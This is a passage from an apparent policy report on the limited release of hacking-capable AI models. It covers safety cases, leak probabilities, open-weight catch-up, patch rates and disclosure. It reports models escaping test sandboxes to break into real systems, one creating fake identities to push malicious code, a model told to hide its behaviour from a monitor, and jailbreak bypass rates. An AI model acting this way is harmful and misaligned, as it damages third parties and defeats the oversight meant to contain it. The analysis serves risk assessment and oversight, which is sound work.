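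OpenAI had instructed Astra to hide its behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show that the model does this without being told to. A monitor that also saw Astra's actions caught every successful attack on a honeypot. But the experiment weakens the capability tests too, because testers can't tell what a model can do unless they know it is trying. It could also explain why a safety margin based on earlier models might be too small for this one.

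### Whether a safety case would close the gap

One proposed remedy is to require a safety case before release. Stelling and colleagues write that safety cases for advanced AI usually rely on three arguments: that the model lacks the dangerous ability, that controls would prevent harm even if it has the ability, or that the model is unlikely to attempt harmful actions. OpenAI can't argue that Astra lacks dangerous hacking ability, because it has assigned the model the Critical level. It would have to argue both that its controls would prevent harm, which requires monitors and filters that work, and that Astra is unlikely to attempt harmful actions, a claim the institute's test weakens.

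OpenAI already produces something close to a safety case. Its framework requires an internal Safeguards Report that links each way of causing severe harm to specific safeguards, gives evidence that they work, and assesses the remaining risk. The company published a summary of Astra's report in the system card and withheld details that could help attackers. This precaution is reasonable, but it prevents outsiders from checking the assessment of remaining risk that the company based its decision on.

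Writing the whole argument down in a safety case would make its weak points easier to find. Someone could ask, for example, which claim depends on the chain of thought being readable, and what OpenAI would do if that claim failed. But a safety case can't supply a missing probability, and its argument may be wrong. Suppose a safety case concludes that the chance of a disaster is 1 in 10,000 a year, but there is a 5% chance that the argument contains a serious mistake, in which case the true risk is 1 in 100. The overall risk is then 0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.01, or about 6 in 10,000. That is six times the figure in the safety case, and most of it comes from the chance of a mistake.

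A regulator should therefore ask for the risk limit before the safety case. Otherwise, a developer can write a well-organised argument that the risk is acceptable without saying what acceptable means.

### Measurements that would help

Developers could supply some of the missing figures by reporting how much time and money it takes to defeat the complete system that customers use, with all its safeguards switched on. OpenAI estimates that one part of its automated search for jailbreaks used 200,000 GPU hours, but that measures the testers' effort rather than an attacker's. If skilled teams, each given $100,000 and three months, failed to obtain a working attack, a regulator could at least rule out successful attacks by most small criminal groups.

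A clean result from outside testers would also be stronger evidence if the developer had checked that they can find weaknesses, by secretly planting a known one in the copy of the model they attack. Their failure to find any others would be good evidence that few exist if all four organisations found the planted one, but very weak evidence if none did.

Ordinary statistics work well for failures that happen fairly often. If a model behaves properly in *n* independent trials, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is no higher than about 3/*n*, because a higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Three hundred such trials support a rate below 1%, and three million support a rate below one in a million. The trials must resemble real use, which the conflicting tests of Astra put in doubt. Limited release can help by letting reviewers study real use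 directly. If they read a random sample of 3,000 complete sessions from forty hospitals and power companies and find no unauthorised attack, the rate in such sessions is probably below 1 in 1,000. The sample must be random because reading only the sessions that the monitor flagged would not reveal what it missed. The result would not apply to criminals, who would use the model differently.

Developers could also record forecasts before each release, such as how many accounts they will ban for serious hacking or how long the safeguards will last before someone publishes a way round them. After several releases, they would know how far off their forecasts tend to be. A developer whose past estimates were typically five times too low would have a reason to set its safety margin at a factor of five or more. The EU code implies this by taking the accuracy of past assessments into account.

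These methods work best for hacking, where attempts are frequent and most failures do little harm. They can't measure the probability of an engineered pandemic, because nobody can run the trial and even one failure would be unacceptable. Developers can test individual steps, such as whether a model helps a novice in a laboratory, but the range of estimates for the full sequence will remain wide. If that range extends above the limit, the developer has not shown that the risk is acceptable, and more tests of the same kind are unlikely to change that. The developer would have to remove the dangerous ability or keep it away from anyone who might misuse it.

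## Does restricting access keep the capability restricted?

A developer that can't show that its model's risk is acceptable may still try to keep the dangerous capability from people who would misuse it. Limited release only works if the developer succeeds. In the invented example of the flaw-finding model, limited release was no longer worthwhile once the monthly chance of a leak exceeded about 5.6%.

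Restricting access can fail in four ways. Unauthorized people can get into an approved account. Users can bypass the safeguards on a version the developer offers more widely. Someone can steal a copy of the model. Another developer can build a model with the same ability and release it on looser terms. Events in 2026 provide a good deal of evidence about all of these except theft.

### Unapproved users

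Outsiders got into Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, citing Bloomberg, describes them as members of a private chat group. The group combined one member's access as an Anthropic contractor with information from a data leak at another company. They used the model for harmless tasks such as building simple websites. Bloomberg's source claimed that the group could also use other unreleased Anthropic models. Fortune (2026) reported on 23 April that the group had used Mythos continuously since its release and still had access.

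Anthropic told Bloomberg that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through "one of our third-party vendor environments". The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* adds that the company had found no evidence that its core systems were affected. The details of what the group did therefore come mainly from Bloomberg's source.

One leak is too few to estimate a rate, but the timing is discouraging, because if the chance of a leak were 5.6% a month, only about one release in 18 would leak in its first month. The group also apparently still had access when Bloomberg published its report, which is worrying because quick detection made limited release worthwhile again in the invented example. In that example, though, a leak raised the risk to the level of general release. A few hobbyists building websites raise it far less, and a developer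 can tolerate small leaks more often than large ones.

The risk of a leak depends on the number of accounts as well as the care taken with each. Suppose forty organisations each give 50 employees and contractors access, and each of the 2,000 accounts has a 1 in 10,000 chance a month of reaching the wrong person. The chance of at least one leak a month is then about 18%. To bring it below 5.6%, the developer would have to cut the chance for each account to about 1 in 35,000. Each new partner adds accounts, so the developer has to secure every account better to keep the overall risk from rising.

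### Bypassed safeguards

If a public version of a model has much the same capability as a restricted one, the restriction is only as strong as the public version's safeguards. OpenAI, for example, gives only vetted defenders access to versions of its models with fewer guardrails, but an outsider who bypasses the guardrails on the public versions may get much of the same help.

Those safeguards vary greatly between developers. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the safeguards of Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.3 in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

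Fasano and colleagues were writing for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but other testers have found similar weaknesses in open-weight models. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive tasks set by Irregular, which also tested Astra. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested DeepSeek V4-Pro for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the model occasionally refused, and the testers tried again.

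The result for Claude is weaker evidence because developers are most likely to have prepared for simple techniques, and a model that withstands those may still fail against a skilled team with months to work. In OpenAI's tests of Astra, 8.5% of prepared jailbreaks got past the model's own refusals, which suggests that some attackers would succeed if no outer filter stopped them.

### Stolen and copied models

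Stealing a model's weights does more lasting damage than getting into an account because, as with open weights, the developer can't switch off a stolen copy. There is little public evidence about how likely theft is. The group that used Mythos Preview apparently reached it through a contractor's environment and did not take its weights. The best-known leak of weights is from 2023, when Meta offered those of its LLaMA model only to approved researchers and somebody posted them online about a week later. That was easier than stealing Mythos would be, because the approved researchers received the files, whereas customers of a closed model send their requests to computers that the developer controls. The absence of a known theft is weak reassurance, though, because a government that had stolen a model would have good reason to keep quiet about it.

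A competitor can also copy part of a model's ability through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. Restricting access gives some protection against this, since a company can't train on answers it can't obtain. The UK and US government institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found it well behind leading US models at hacking. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain the gap. This is plausible, because where public US models refuse to help with attacks, a model trained on their answers would have few examples to learn from. But it is a conjecture, and Kimi K3 was still better at hacking than GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model AISI had tested until then.

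### A second company with the same ability

A competitor can develop the same ability itself without copying anything. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it expected another company to need six to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), but OpenAI needed about a month.

The best evidence comes from a simulated attack on a company's network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that GPT-5.5 had also succeeded in 3 of 10, compared with 2 of 10 in earlier news reports. By then AISI had tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and also completed a second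 simulated attack, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10.

Anthropic may therefore have regained a lead by continuing to train the same model, though two equally good models could easily differ by three successes in ten attempts. Any such lead was also short-lived, since Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber outperformed Mythos 5, Anthropic's newer restricted model, on key benchmarks.

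Some of this capability was never exclusive to the restricted models. Axios notes that researchers can find many of the same flaws without them. Aisle, a security company, claims that its own system outperforms Mythos in several tests, but that claim needs outside checking.

After OpenAI's success, Anthropic was no longer the only company with the capability, but criminals did not gain it immediately because they still had to get past a check or a filter. If restriction is meant to keep the capability from attackers, the most important date is when someone releases an equally capable model that attackers can use without effective safeguards.

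### When open-weight models catch up

Open-weight models are the most likely source of such a release. In July 2026, AISI compared two of them with earlier closed models. On short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months before it. On simulated networks, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

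The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, also found that GLM-5.2 was well short of the strongest US models. But it judged that the model was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out.

These comparisons don't show when open-weight models would match a sudden advance. AISI warns of this for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which improved on earlier models much faster than the previous trend. GLM-5.3 was the first serious test. Z.ai trained it specifically to find flaws, letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai's security partners had only a two-week head start before the company published the weights under a licence that lets anyone use and change the model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with the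 lasting registration rules that OpenAI and Anthropic apply to their most capable hacking models.

Researchers disagree about whether GLM-5.3 has caught up with Mythos Preview. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that, in a test of attacks on part of the Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. These results are too close to show a real difference. Fasano and colleagues conclude that models with similar abilities "have now arrived". If they are right, attackers had to wait less than five months after the April announcement, which is shorter than the six-month minimum Anthropic had given for a rival's release.

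In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry uses an index of several hacking benchmarks to place GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. GLM-5.3 came out in August, so by this measure it matches the best closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. NIST estimates a lag of about four months, which would instead match it to those of April, when Mythos was announced.

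| Estimate | Open-weight models | What it measures | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The best since January 2026 | General ability | 4 on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short hacking tasks | 5 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Attacks on simulated networks | Just under 7 |
| NIST, September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | About 4 |
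| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Index of hacking ability | 6–7 |

The disagreement probably arises because the tests measure different things. A model can match Mythos Preview at attacking one piece of software and still be worse at long, multi-stage attacks. In Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, whereas GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a similar but not identical set. An attacker who only needs a way into a browser may therefore have had a Mythos-level tool since August, while one who wants to take over a company network may have to wait longer.

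Models improve quickly enough that even a delay of four to seven months matters. AISI estimated in February that the length of the hacking tasks the best models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, the best closed model can complete tasks about 1.8 times as long (2^(4/4.7)) as an open-weight model four months behind can, and about 2.8 times as long as one seven months behind can. The difference could be larger just after a jump like the one in April.

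On tasks that both models always solved, AISI's costs were $12.50 a task for Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. Once an open-weight model reaches a given level of capability, attackers may be able to try forty times as often for the same money as they could with a closed model.

### When the model exceeds its instructions

Choosing customers carefully protects against misuse, where a person deliberately uses the model to do harm, but much less against misbehaviour, where the model goes beyond what its user asked for.

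The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 involved models that OpenAI had not released. Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes a model that found unknown flaws, escaped its test environment and broke into another organisation's working systems. Stricter vetting of customers would not have prevented the break-in, because no customer was involved.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its past tests. By the end of July, it had found that Claude models had reached the real systems of three organisations during exercises that were supposed to be isolated, according to Alspach (2026) in *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack*. One model got into a working database, another published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded, and a third scanned about 9,000 targets. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster,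 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed a fourth case of unauthorised access in September.

Limiting access to trustworthy users doesn't solve the problem either, because the model itself can act harmfully. AISI is about as well vetted as a user can be, yet when it evaluated the restricted Mythos 5 in July, the model created fake identities and used them to submit malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself called the behaviour severe.

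Limited release can still reduce this danger because people use the model less. Suppose a model attacks something outside its assignment in 1 of every 100,000 sessions. There would be about four such attacks a month if forty organisations ran 400,000 sessions in total, and about 400 if a general release led to 40 million sessions. But vetting users doesn't lower the rate per session, which could be higher under limited release because approved defenders ask for hacking more often than the public does and may have a version with fewer filters. The developer also needs to confine the model technically and check that the confinement works, since Anthropic had believed that its exercises were isolated.

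### How much time restriction buys

The evidence suggests that restricting access delays attackers from getting a model's hacking capability by roughly four to seven months, until a comparable open-weight model appears. A leak or theft could end the delay sooner. Suppose an equivalent open-weight model will appear after five months, and until then there is a 10% chance at the start of each month that serious attackers get the restricted one. The expected period of protection is 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + 0.9⁴ + 0.9⁵, or about 3.7 months. Halving the monthly chance of a leak would raise this to about 4.3 months, a slightly larger gain than if the open-weight model took a month longer to appear. The developer can also improve account security by itself, whereas it has little control over its rivals.

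The delay is useful only if defenders can fix flaws in time. Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 flaws in important software with Mythos Preview, but a flaw stays dangerous until users install the fix. Publishing a fix can also help attackers, because it shows them where the flaw was. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the updates. It did this for six releases, at about $1,000 each. Software companies that found flaws during the delay therefore have to deliver fixes sooner after publishing them.

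Some users will always be slow to adapt. Papadatos, a co-author of the risk framework by Campos and colleagues, points out in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital cannot. Four months may be enough for a browser maker that updates its users' browsers automatically, but not for a hospital whose old equipment needs the manufacturer's approval for every change.

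A developer can renew the head start with each new model, as long as it stays ahead of open-weight developers. Defenders would then have a few months to deal with each new level of ability, though the older levels would remain available to others. A developer therefore shouldn't accept a risk on the assumption that the ability will stay restricted for years.

These figures apply only to hacking, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its results. A delay of a few months would help much less against an engineered virus. Software companies can repair a known flaw within days, but developing, making and distributing a vaccine takes much longer, and nobody can start on one for a virus that doesn't exist yet.

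## Do the benefits reach the public under limited release?

In the invented example of the flaw-finding model, limited release kept 30% of the benefit of general release. With a real model, the share depends on how many of its findings lead to fixes that users install. Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 is the best evidence so far, because the company publishes how many flaws its models have found and how many of these flaws others have fixed.

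### The decision of April 2026

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview widely on 24 February, after a 24-hour review of whether it might damage the company's own systems. During testing, the model found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers and wrote attacks that exploited them, without human help. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published on 7 April, the company decided to offer the model only to selected organisations for defensive security work, largely because of these abilities.

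Anthropic concluded that "catastrophic risks remain low" for the model after considering four risks: known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, novel kinds, models that pursue aims their developers did not intend, and the automation of AI research. Hacking was not one of the four. Anthropic expected the risk from novel weapons to stay low even under general release, though with substantial uncertainty. It added in a footnote that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it to withhold the model from the public.

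Anthropic deserves credit for restricting the model, because its own policy did not require it to give up the income from a general release. But because the restriction was voluntary, Anthropic can also lift it at its own discretion, and the policy presumably set no test that Anthropic had to pass before giving more people access.

### The terms of Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing began with eleven outside partners, including large technology companies, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They could use the model only for cybersecurity, such as simulating attacks on their own systems or searching for flaws in their own code and in open-source software. Anyone may read, use and change open-source software, which often depends on a few volunteer maintainers.

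In *Project Glasswing* (2026), its announcement of the programme, Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits for the model. After that, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) of input and $125 per million of output. Anthropic also donated $4 million to open-source security organisations. It therefore offered up to 25 times as much for running the model as it gave to the groups that support maintainers. Partners can use the model to write fixes as well as find flaws, but the credits don't pay volunteers for the time they spend checking reports.

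Participants have to accept some monitoring. Anthropic keeps customers' data from its Mythos models for 30 days by default to check for misuse, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

Anthropic also promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned and which flaws had been fixed, as far as it could disclose them. It published an update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), after 45 days, on 22 May. The update gives totals for the flaws found and several examples of fixes, but no total for the flaws partners had fixed in their own software. Some of the secrecy came from the partners, who had asked for confidentiality agreements at the start. Tech Brew reported in May that Anthropic had begun to let them share findings with other companies, regulators and the public.

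### From candidates to fixes

Better data are available for open-source software, which Anthropic scans itself. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a May post to a security mailing list, passed on the first public counts of reports and fixes. Anthropic (2026) gives the counts for 2 November, which cover all its Claude models.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
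|---|---|---|
| Candidates found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Confirmed by human reviewers | 1,587, counting only those the model had rated serious | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 97 | 629 |

The public benefits only from what the last row counts. Maintainers had fixed 6% of the reported flaws by May and 12% by November. Between those dates, Anthropic sent them about 650 new reports a month, and they released about 100 fixes a month. Some reports are wrong, so the backlog of real flaws is smaller than the backlog of reports. Anthropic had sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without an independent review.

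Even the dashboard's figure of 629 is in dispute. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, compared the dashboard with the ledger in which Anthropic lists individual findings. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that he found only 217 entries marked as fixed in November. Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) gave the September figures as 421 on the dashboard and 202 in the ledger, so the gap has grown from 219 to 412. Anthropic says that maintainers sometimes release a fix without announcing it and that it uses Claude to look for such fixes, which could explain part of the difference. It had not answered the magazine's questions by publication.

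The 217 fixes are about 0.6% of all candidates, but this figure makes the programme look worse than it is. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected flaw that Claude produced, before anyone had checked it, so the total can include false alarms that need no fix. The share of reported flaws that maintainers have fixed is a fairer measure, and it is still low after seven months.

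Anthropic's figures also overstate how useful the findings are. Outside security firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed in full, but that figure includes flaws somebody had already reported and flaws the maintainer is unlikely to fix. In Garrity's September analysis of findings that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated for severity, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had analysed by early November, 19 were not security flaws and six were confirmed as low-severity flaws.

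Stenberg's results come from one project, and other software may have more serious undiscovered flaws. Anthropic's examples include a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library used by billions of devices. The flaw, which the library's maintainers have fixed, would have let an attacker set up a convincing fake website for a bank. One fix like that could be worth more than hundreds of minor ones, so neither 217 nor 629 is a good measure of the total benefit.

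The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, called the project "a fantastic PR move" and objected that Anthropic withheld the details needed to check its claims. Anthropic says that publishing a flaw before users have the fix would help attackers. That is a good reason to withhold the details of unfixed flaws, but not to withhold the total number of flaws its partners have fixed.

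### Why some owners fix flaws faster

Companies that own their code have been much faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Claude model. One release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many fixes as usual. These fixes also protect people outside Project Glasswing. A clinic that uses Firefox is safer once its browser updates, even though it has no access to the model.

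Companies can also fix many flaws without the restricted model. In May, Anthropic reported that customers of Claude Security, its service for checking a company's code, had fixed over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7, which was already on general release. Open-source maintainers had fixed less than a third as many by November, even by Anthropic's higher count. Anthropic's explanation is that the companies were fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. The flaws fixed with Opus 4.7 may have been easier to find or less serious, but the comparison suggests that having staff available to fix flaws matters more than using the strongest model.

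Volunteers were already short of time. In May, Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux operating system, called its private security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers using the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (2026) reports that security messages to the team behind OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the internet's traffic, rose from about nine a month to roughly 70. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

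Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* argues that efforts to find flaws are likely to fail if they ignore the health of the projects that have to respond. Some help has come since. In July, the US government started Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate reports and repairs, and companies have announced at least five joint projects. In August, Anthropic offered another $35 million in credits to organisations that help maintainers (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*). In October, it launched a scanner that maintainers can run on request, but they have to sort the results themselves. That may add to the work for a project like curl, where more than half the analysed reports were not security flaws.

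When too few people are available to fix flaws, repairs are slow. This reduces the benefit of both limited and general release, but it also makes general release more dangerous. If anyone could have used Mythos Preview in April, maintainers would have received even more reports, and attackers could have searched for the same unfixed flaws.

### From a fix to a protected user

Anthropic counts a flaw as fixed when maintainers release a fix, but it warns that users may not have installed the new version. Firefox usually updates itself, while a company that built its billing system from dozens of open-source parts has to work out which part has the flaw, then test and install the new version. *AI makes finding open source flaws easier* (Kumari, 2026) describes an IBM and Red Hat estimate for a hypothetical flaw in a common Java tool. About 285,000 business applications might contain it, and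 fixing them separately would take 5.7 million hours of work, or 20 hours each.

IBM and Red Hat also cite a study in which flaws in third-party software had a half-life of 358 days, so half were still unrepaired after almost a year. If repairs follow that pattern, the share of affected systems still vulnerable after *t* days is 2^(−*t*/358). Restricting a hacking model seems to give defenders a head start of roughly four to seven months before an open-weight model catches up. About 21% of affected systems would have the fix after four months, and about 34% after seven. On these figures, most users of such software would still be exposed when the head start ends, even if the maintainer had released the fix on the first day.

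That calculation is probably too pessimistic for the worst flaws, which companies tend to repair first. Another study cited by IBM and Red Hat found that serious flaws in applications and the interfaces between them took an average of about 55 days to repair.

### Who got access, and when

Anthropic first widened Project Glasswing on 2 June, adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Many were in power, water, health care and communications, which the first group had barely covered. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that for most of these partners, a major attack could affect over 100 million people. NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, were among those to gain access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

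Choosing organisations by how many people depend on them is a sensible way to get a large benefit from few users. But Anthropic also wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. About 200 had them in June, which is at most one in a thousand of those expected to need them.

Limited release left some people worse off than others. A small business that runs only common software benefits when Microsoft or Mozilla fixes that software. A regional hospital that uses a records system custom-built by a local firm gets little help, because no partner is responsible for that code. Independent researchers and smaller security firms were also at a disadvantage, since a security firm without the model has to compete for customers against firms that have it. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026)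 reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, and that AI companies had begun to help decide which defenders could use the best tools.

On 6 October, Anthropic replaced this selection with a system that accepts applications. Its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has three levels of access to the Mythos models and to versions of Anthropic's other leading models that block fewer security requests.

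| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to attacks, studying malicious software, checking flaws | Authorised simulated attacks, writing attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Users per organisation | No set limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
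| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, though longer at present | None |

An individual can now apply for Defense Access with an identity document, a paid subscription and a description of their security work. The higher levels require more evidence, such as professional certificates, background checks on staff, or a record of published flaws. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applications for Specialized Access. Existing members of Project Glasswing move to that level.

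This answers much of the complaint that defenders were excluded, but it came six months after the announcement. Open-source maintainers could apply for Mythos Preview through another programme in April. Independent researchers who were not maintainers could not, and they were able to download the open-weight model GLM-5.3 in August, before they could apply for a Mythos model. Wider access also raises the risk of another leak like the one in April.

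Anthropic gives some defenders a model's findings without access to the model. Since August, Claude Security customers have been able to have a Mythos model check their own code. According to SecurityWeek, they receive a list of flaws with suggested fixes, and a human has to approve each fix. Customers never instruct the model directly, so someone who stole a customer's password could not ask it to attack a bank. The method has a weakness for open-source code, which anyone can copy and submit as their own. An attacker who did that would still need another tool to turn the findings into a working attack.

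### One model in two versions

Anthropic restricted who could use Mythos Preview and permitted its use only for cybersecurity. A chemist could not use the model to plan an experiment, even though the restriction was prompted by the danger of hacking. In early June, the company wrote that it still had not developed safeguards strong enough for a general release. A week later, it released Claude Fable 5, a version of its new Mythos 5 model with filters that stop dangerous requests.

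The timing is odd, but Anthropic's explanation of the difficulty suggests that it managed this by making its filters stronger and accepting that they would be less precise. Safeguards against hacking have to be strong enough to stop attackers and precise enough to let defenders work. An Anthropic manager told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative with Fable 5, so its filters would also block some legitimate security work.

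On 9 November, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 to the public and Mythos 5.2 to vetted organisations only. Both use the same underlying model. Fable blocks simulated attacks, the writing of attack code and most biology research, and an older Claude model answers those requests instead. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic measured about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1 and says the safeguards are just as robust. If Anthropic's own assessment is right, Fable became more useful to the public without becoming less safe.

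The model also has to be safe when approved users run it. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. The lower rate supports wider access to Mythos 5.2. However, Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 more often expressed suspicion that they were being tested than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

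Google staggered access to Gemini 4 Argon, giving it first to cyber defenders in its Fairwind programme on 30 September 2026. With a staggered release, everyone else only has to wait, and the developer doesn't have to decide which requests to block permanently. But with a repair half-life of 358 days, only about 6% of repairs would be finished during a one-month head start.

### Security, science and ordinary work

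Splitting a model into two versions preserves some benefits much better than others. The table compares which benefits reach people outside Anthropic under each arrangement.

| Benefit | Mythos Preview in April | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November |
|---|---|---|
| Safer software | Fixes from about 50 organisations and the projects Anthropic scans | Fixes from any defender who passes the checks |
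| Medicine and biology | None | Vetted life scientists use the full model; others mostly get an older one |
| Other science | None | Everyone can use the full model |
| Ordinary work | None | Everyone can use the full model, apart from mistaken blocks |

For security, the extra benefit of the most restricted model now seems fairly small. In a test of 1,829 already public flaws, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% and Claude Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, found 81.3%, or about 150 fewer. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) cites a footnote in which Anthropic calls the two models roughly equal on its other tests of this ability. Some defenders see a larger difference. Mozilla reports that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled its results compared with Mythos 5.1, and an unnamed security firm told Anthropic that every other leading model it tried had missed one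 in six of the confirmed flaws that Mythos found.

Science outside biology loses very little under the split. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. The two are the same model apart from the filters, so the filters account for the 0.7-point gap. Anthropic also says that Fable solved two open problems in theoretical physics, on black holes and quantum gravity. If Anthropic had restricted the model as it restricted Mythos Preview, physicists would have had to wait for such help because of a danger unrelated to their work.

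The public would also have missed an improvement in ordinary work if only vetted organisations could have used Fable 5.2. On the Remote Labor Index, a test of paid remote work, it scored 41.3%, compared with 21.3% for Opus 5.5, Anthropic's best alternative on general release. The loss would be smaller for simple tasks, for which Anthropic still recommends Opus 5.5.

Medicine keeps the smallest share of the benefits under limited release. Mythos 5.2 developed a method for predicting the structure of the protein shells of certain viruses, which doctors use to carry genes into patients' cells. The method accurately modelled 28 of 34 shells. An unvetted biologist who asked Fable for similar help would probably get an answer from the older Opus 5. Between Fable 5.1 and 5.2, biology blocks fell by about 40%, compared with 60% for security blocks. Life scientists can apply for Mythos through a separate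 verification programme, so those at established laboratories get the benefit later rather than losing it. The restriction is hardest on people who can't easily prove who they are or what they are working on, such as students or researchers at small institutes, and some of them will do without the model.

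## Can disclosure and outside monitoring do what is asked of them?

A developer that releases a risky model under conditions has to notice when a condition fails, and it may have a commercial reason not to look. Outsiders can help by reading what the developer publishes, testing the model before release, monitoring the model and the company afterwards, or stopping the release. In 2026 companies gave outsiders more opportunities to do the first three. Very few outsiders can stop a release, so a company can usually carry on despite a bad finding.

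### What readers of a system card can check

A system card or risk report gives the developer's test results, describes the safeguards and explains why the developer thinks the remaining risk is acceptable. Such disclosure lets attentive readers catch problems. Garrity found the gap between Anthropic's two counts of repaired software flaws because the company had published both. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is hard to monitor, which is how outsiders know.

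Readers can't repeat a company's tests on the version it used, and they rarely see the transcripts. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that a developer could report only results with the safeguards on, which would make the model look less dangerous than it is after a jailbreak. Results also depend on the "harness", the tools and control software around the model. OpenAI advises evaluators to specify which claim a test was designed to examine, because readers can't tell this from a score alone.

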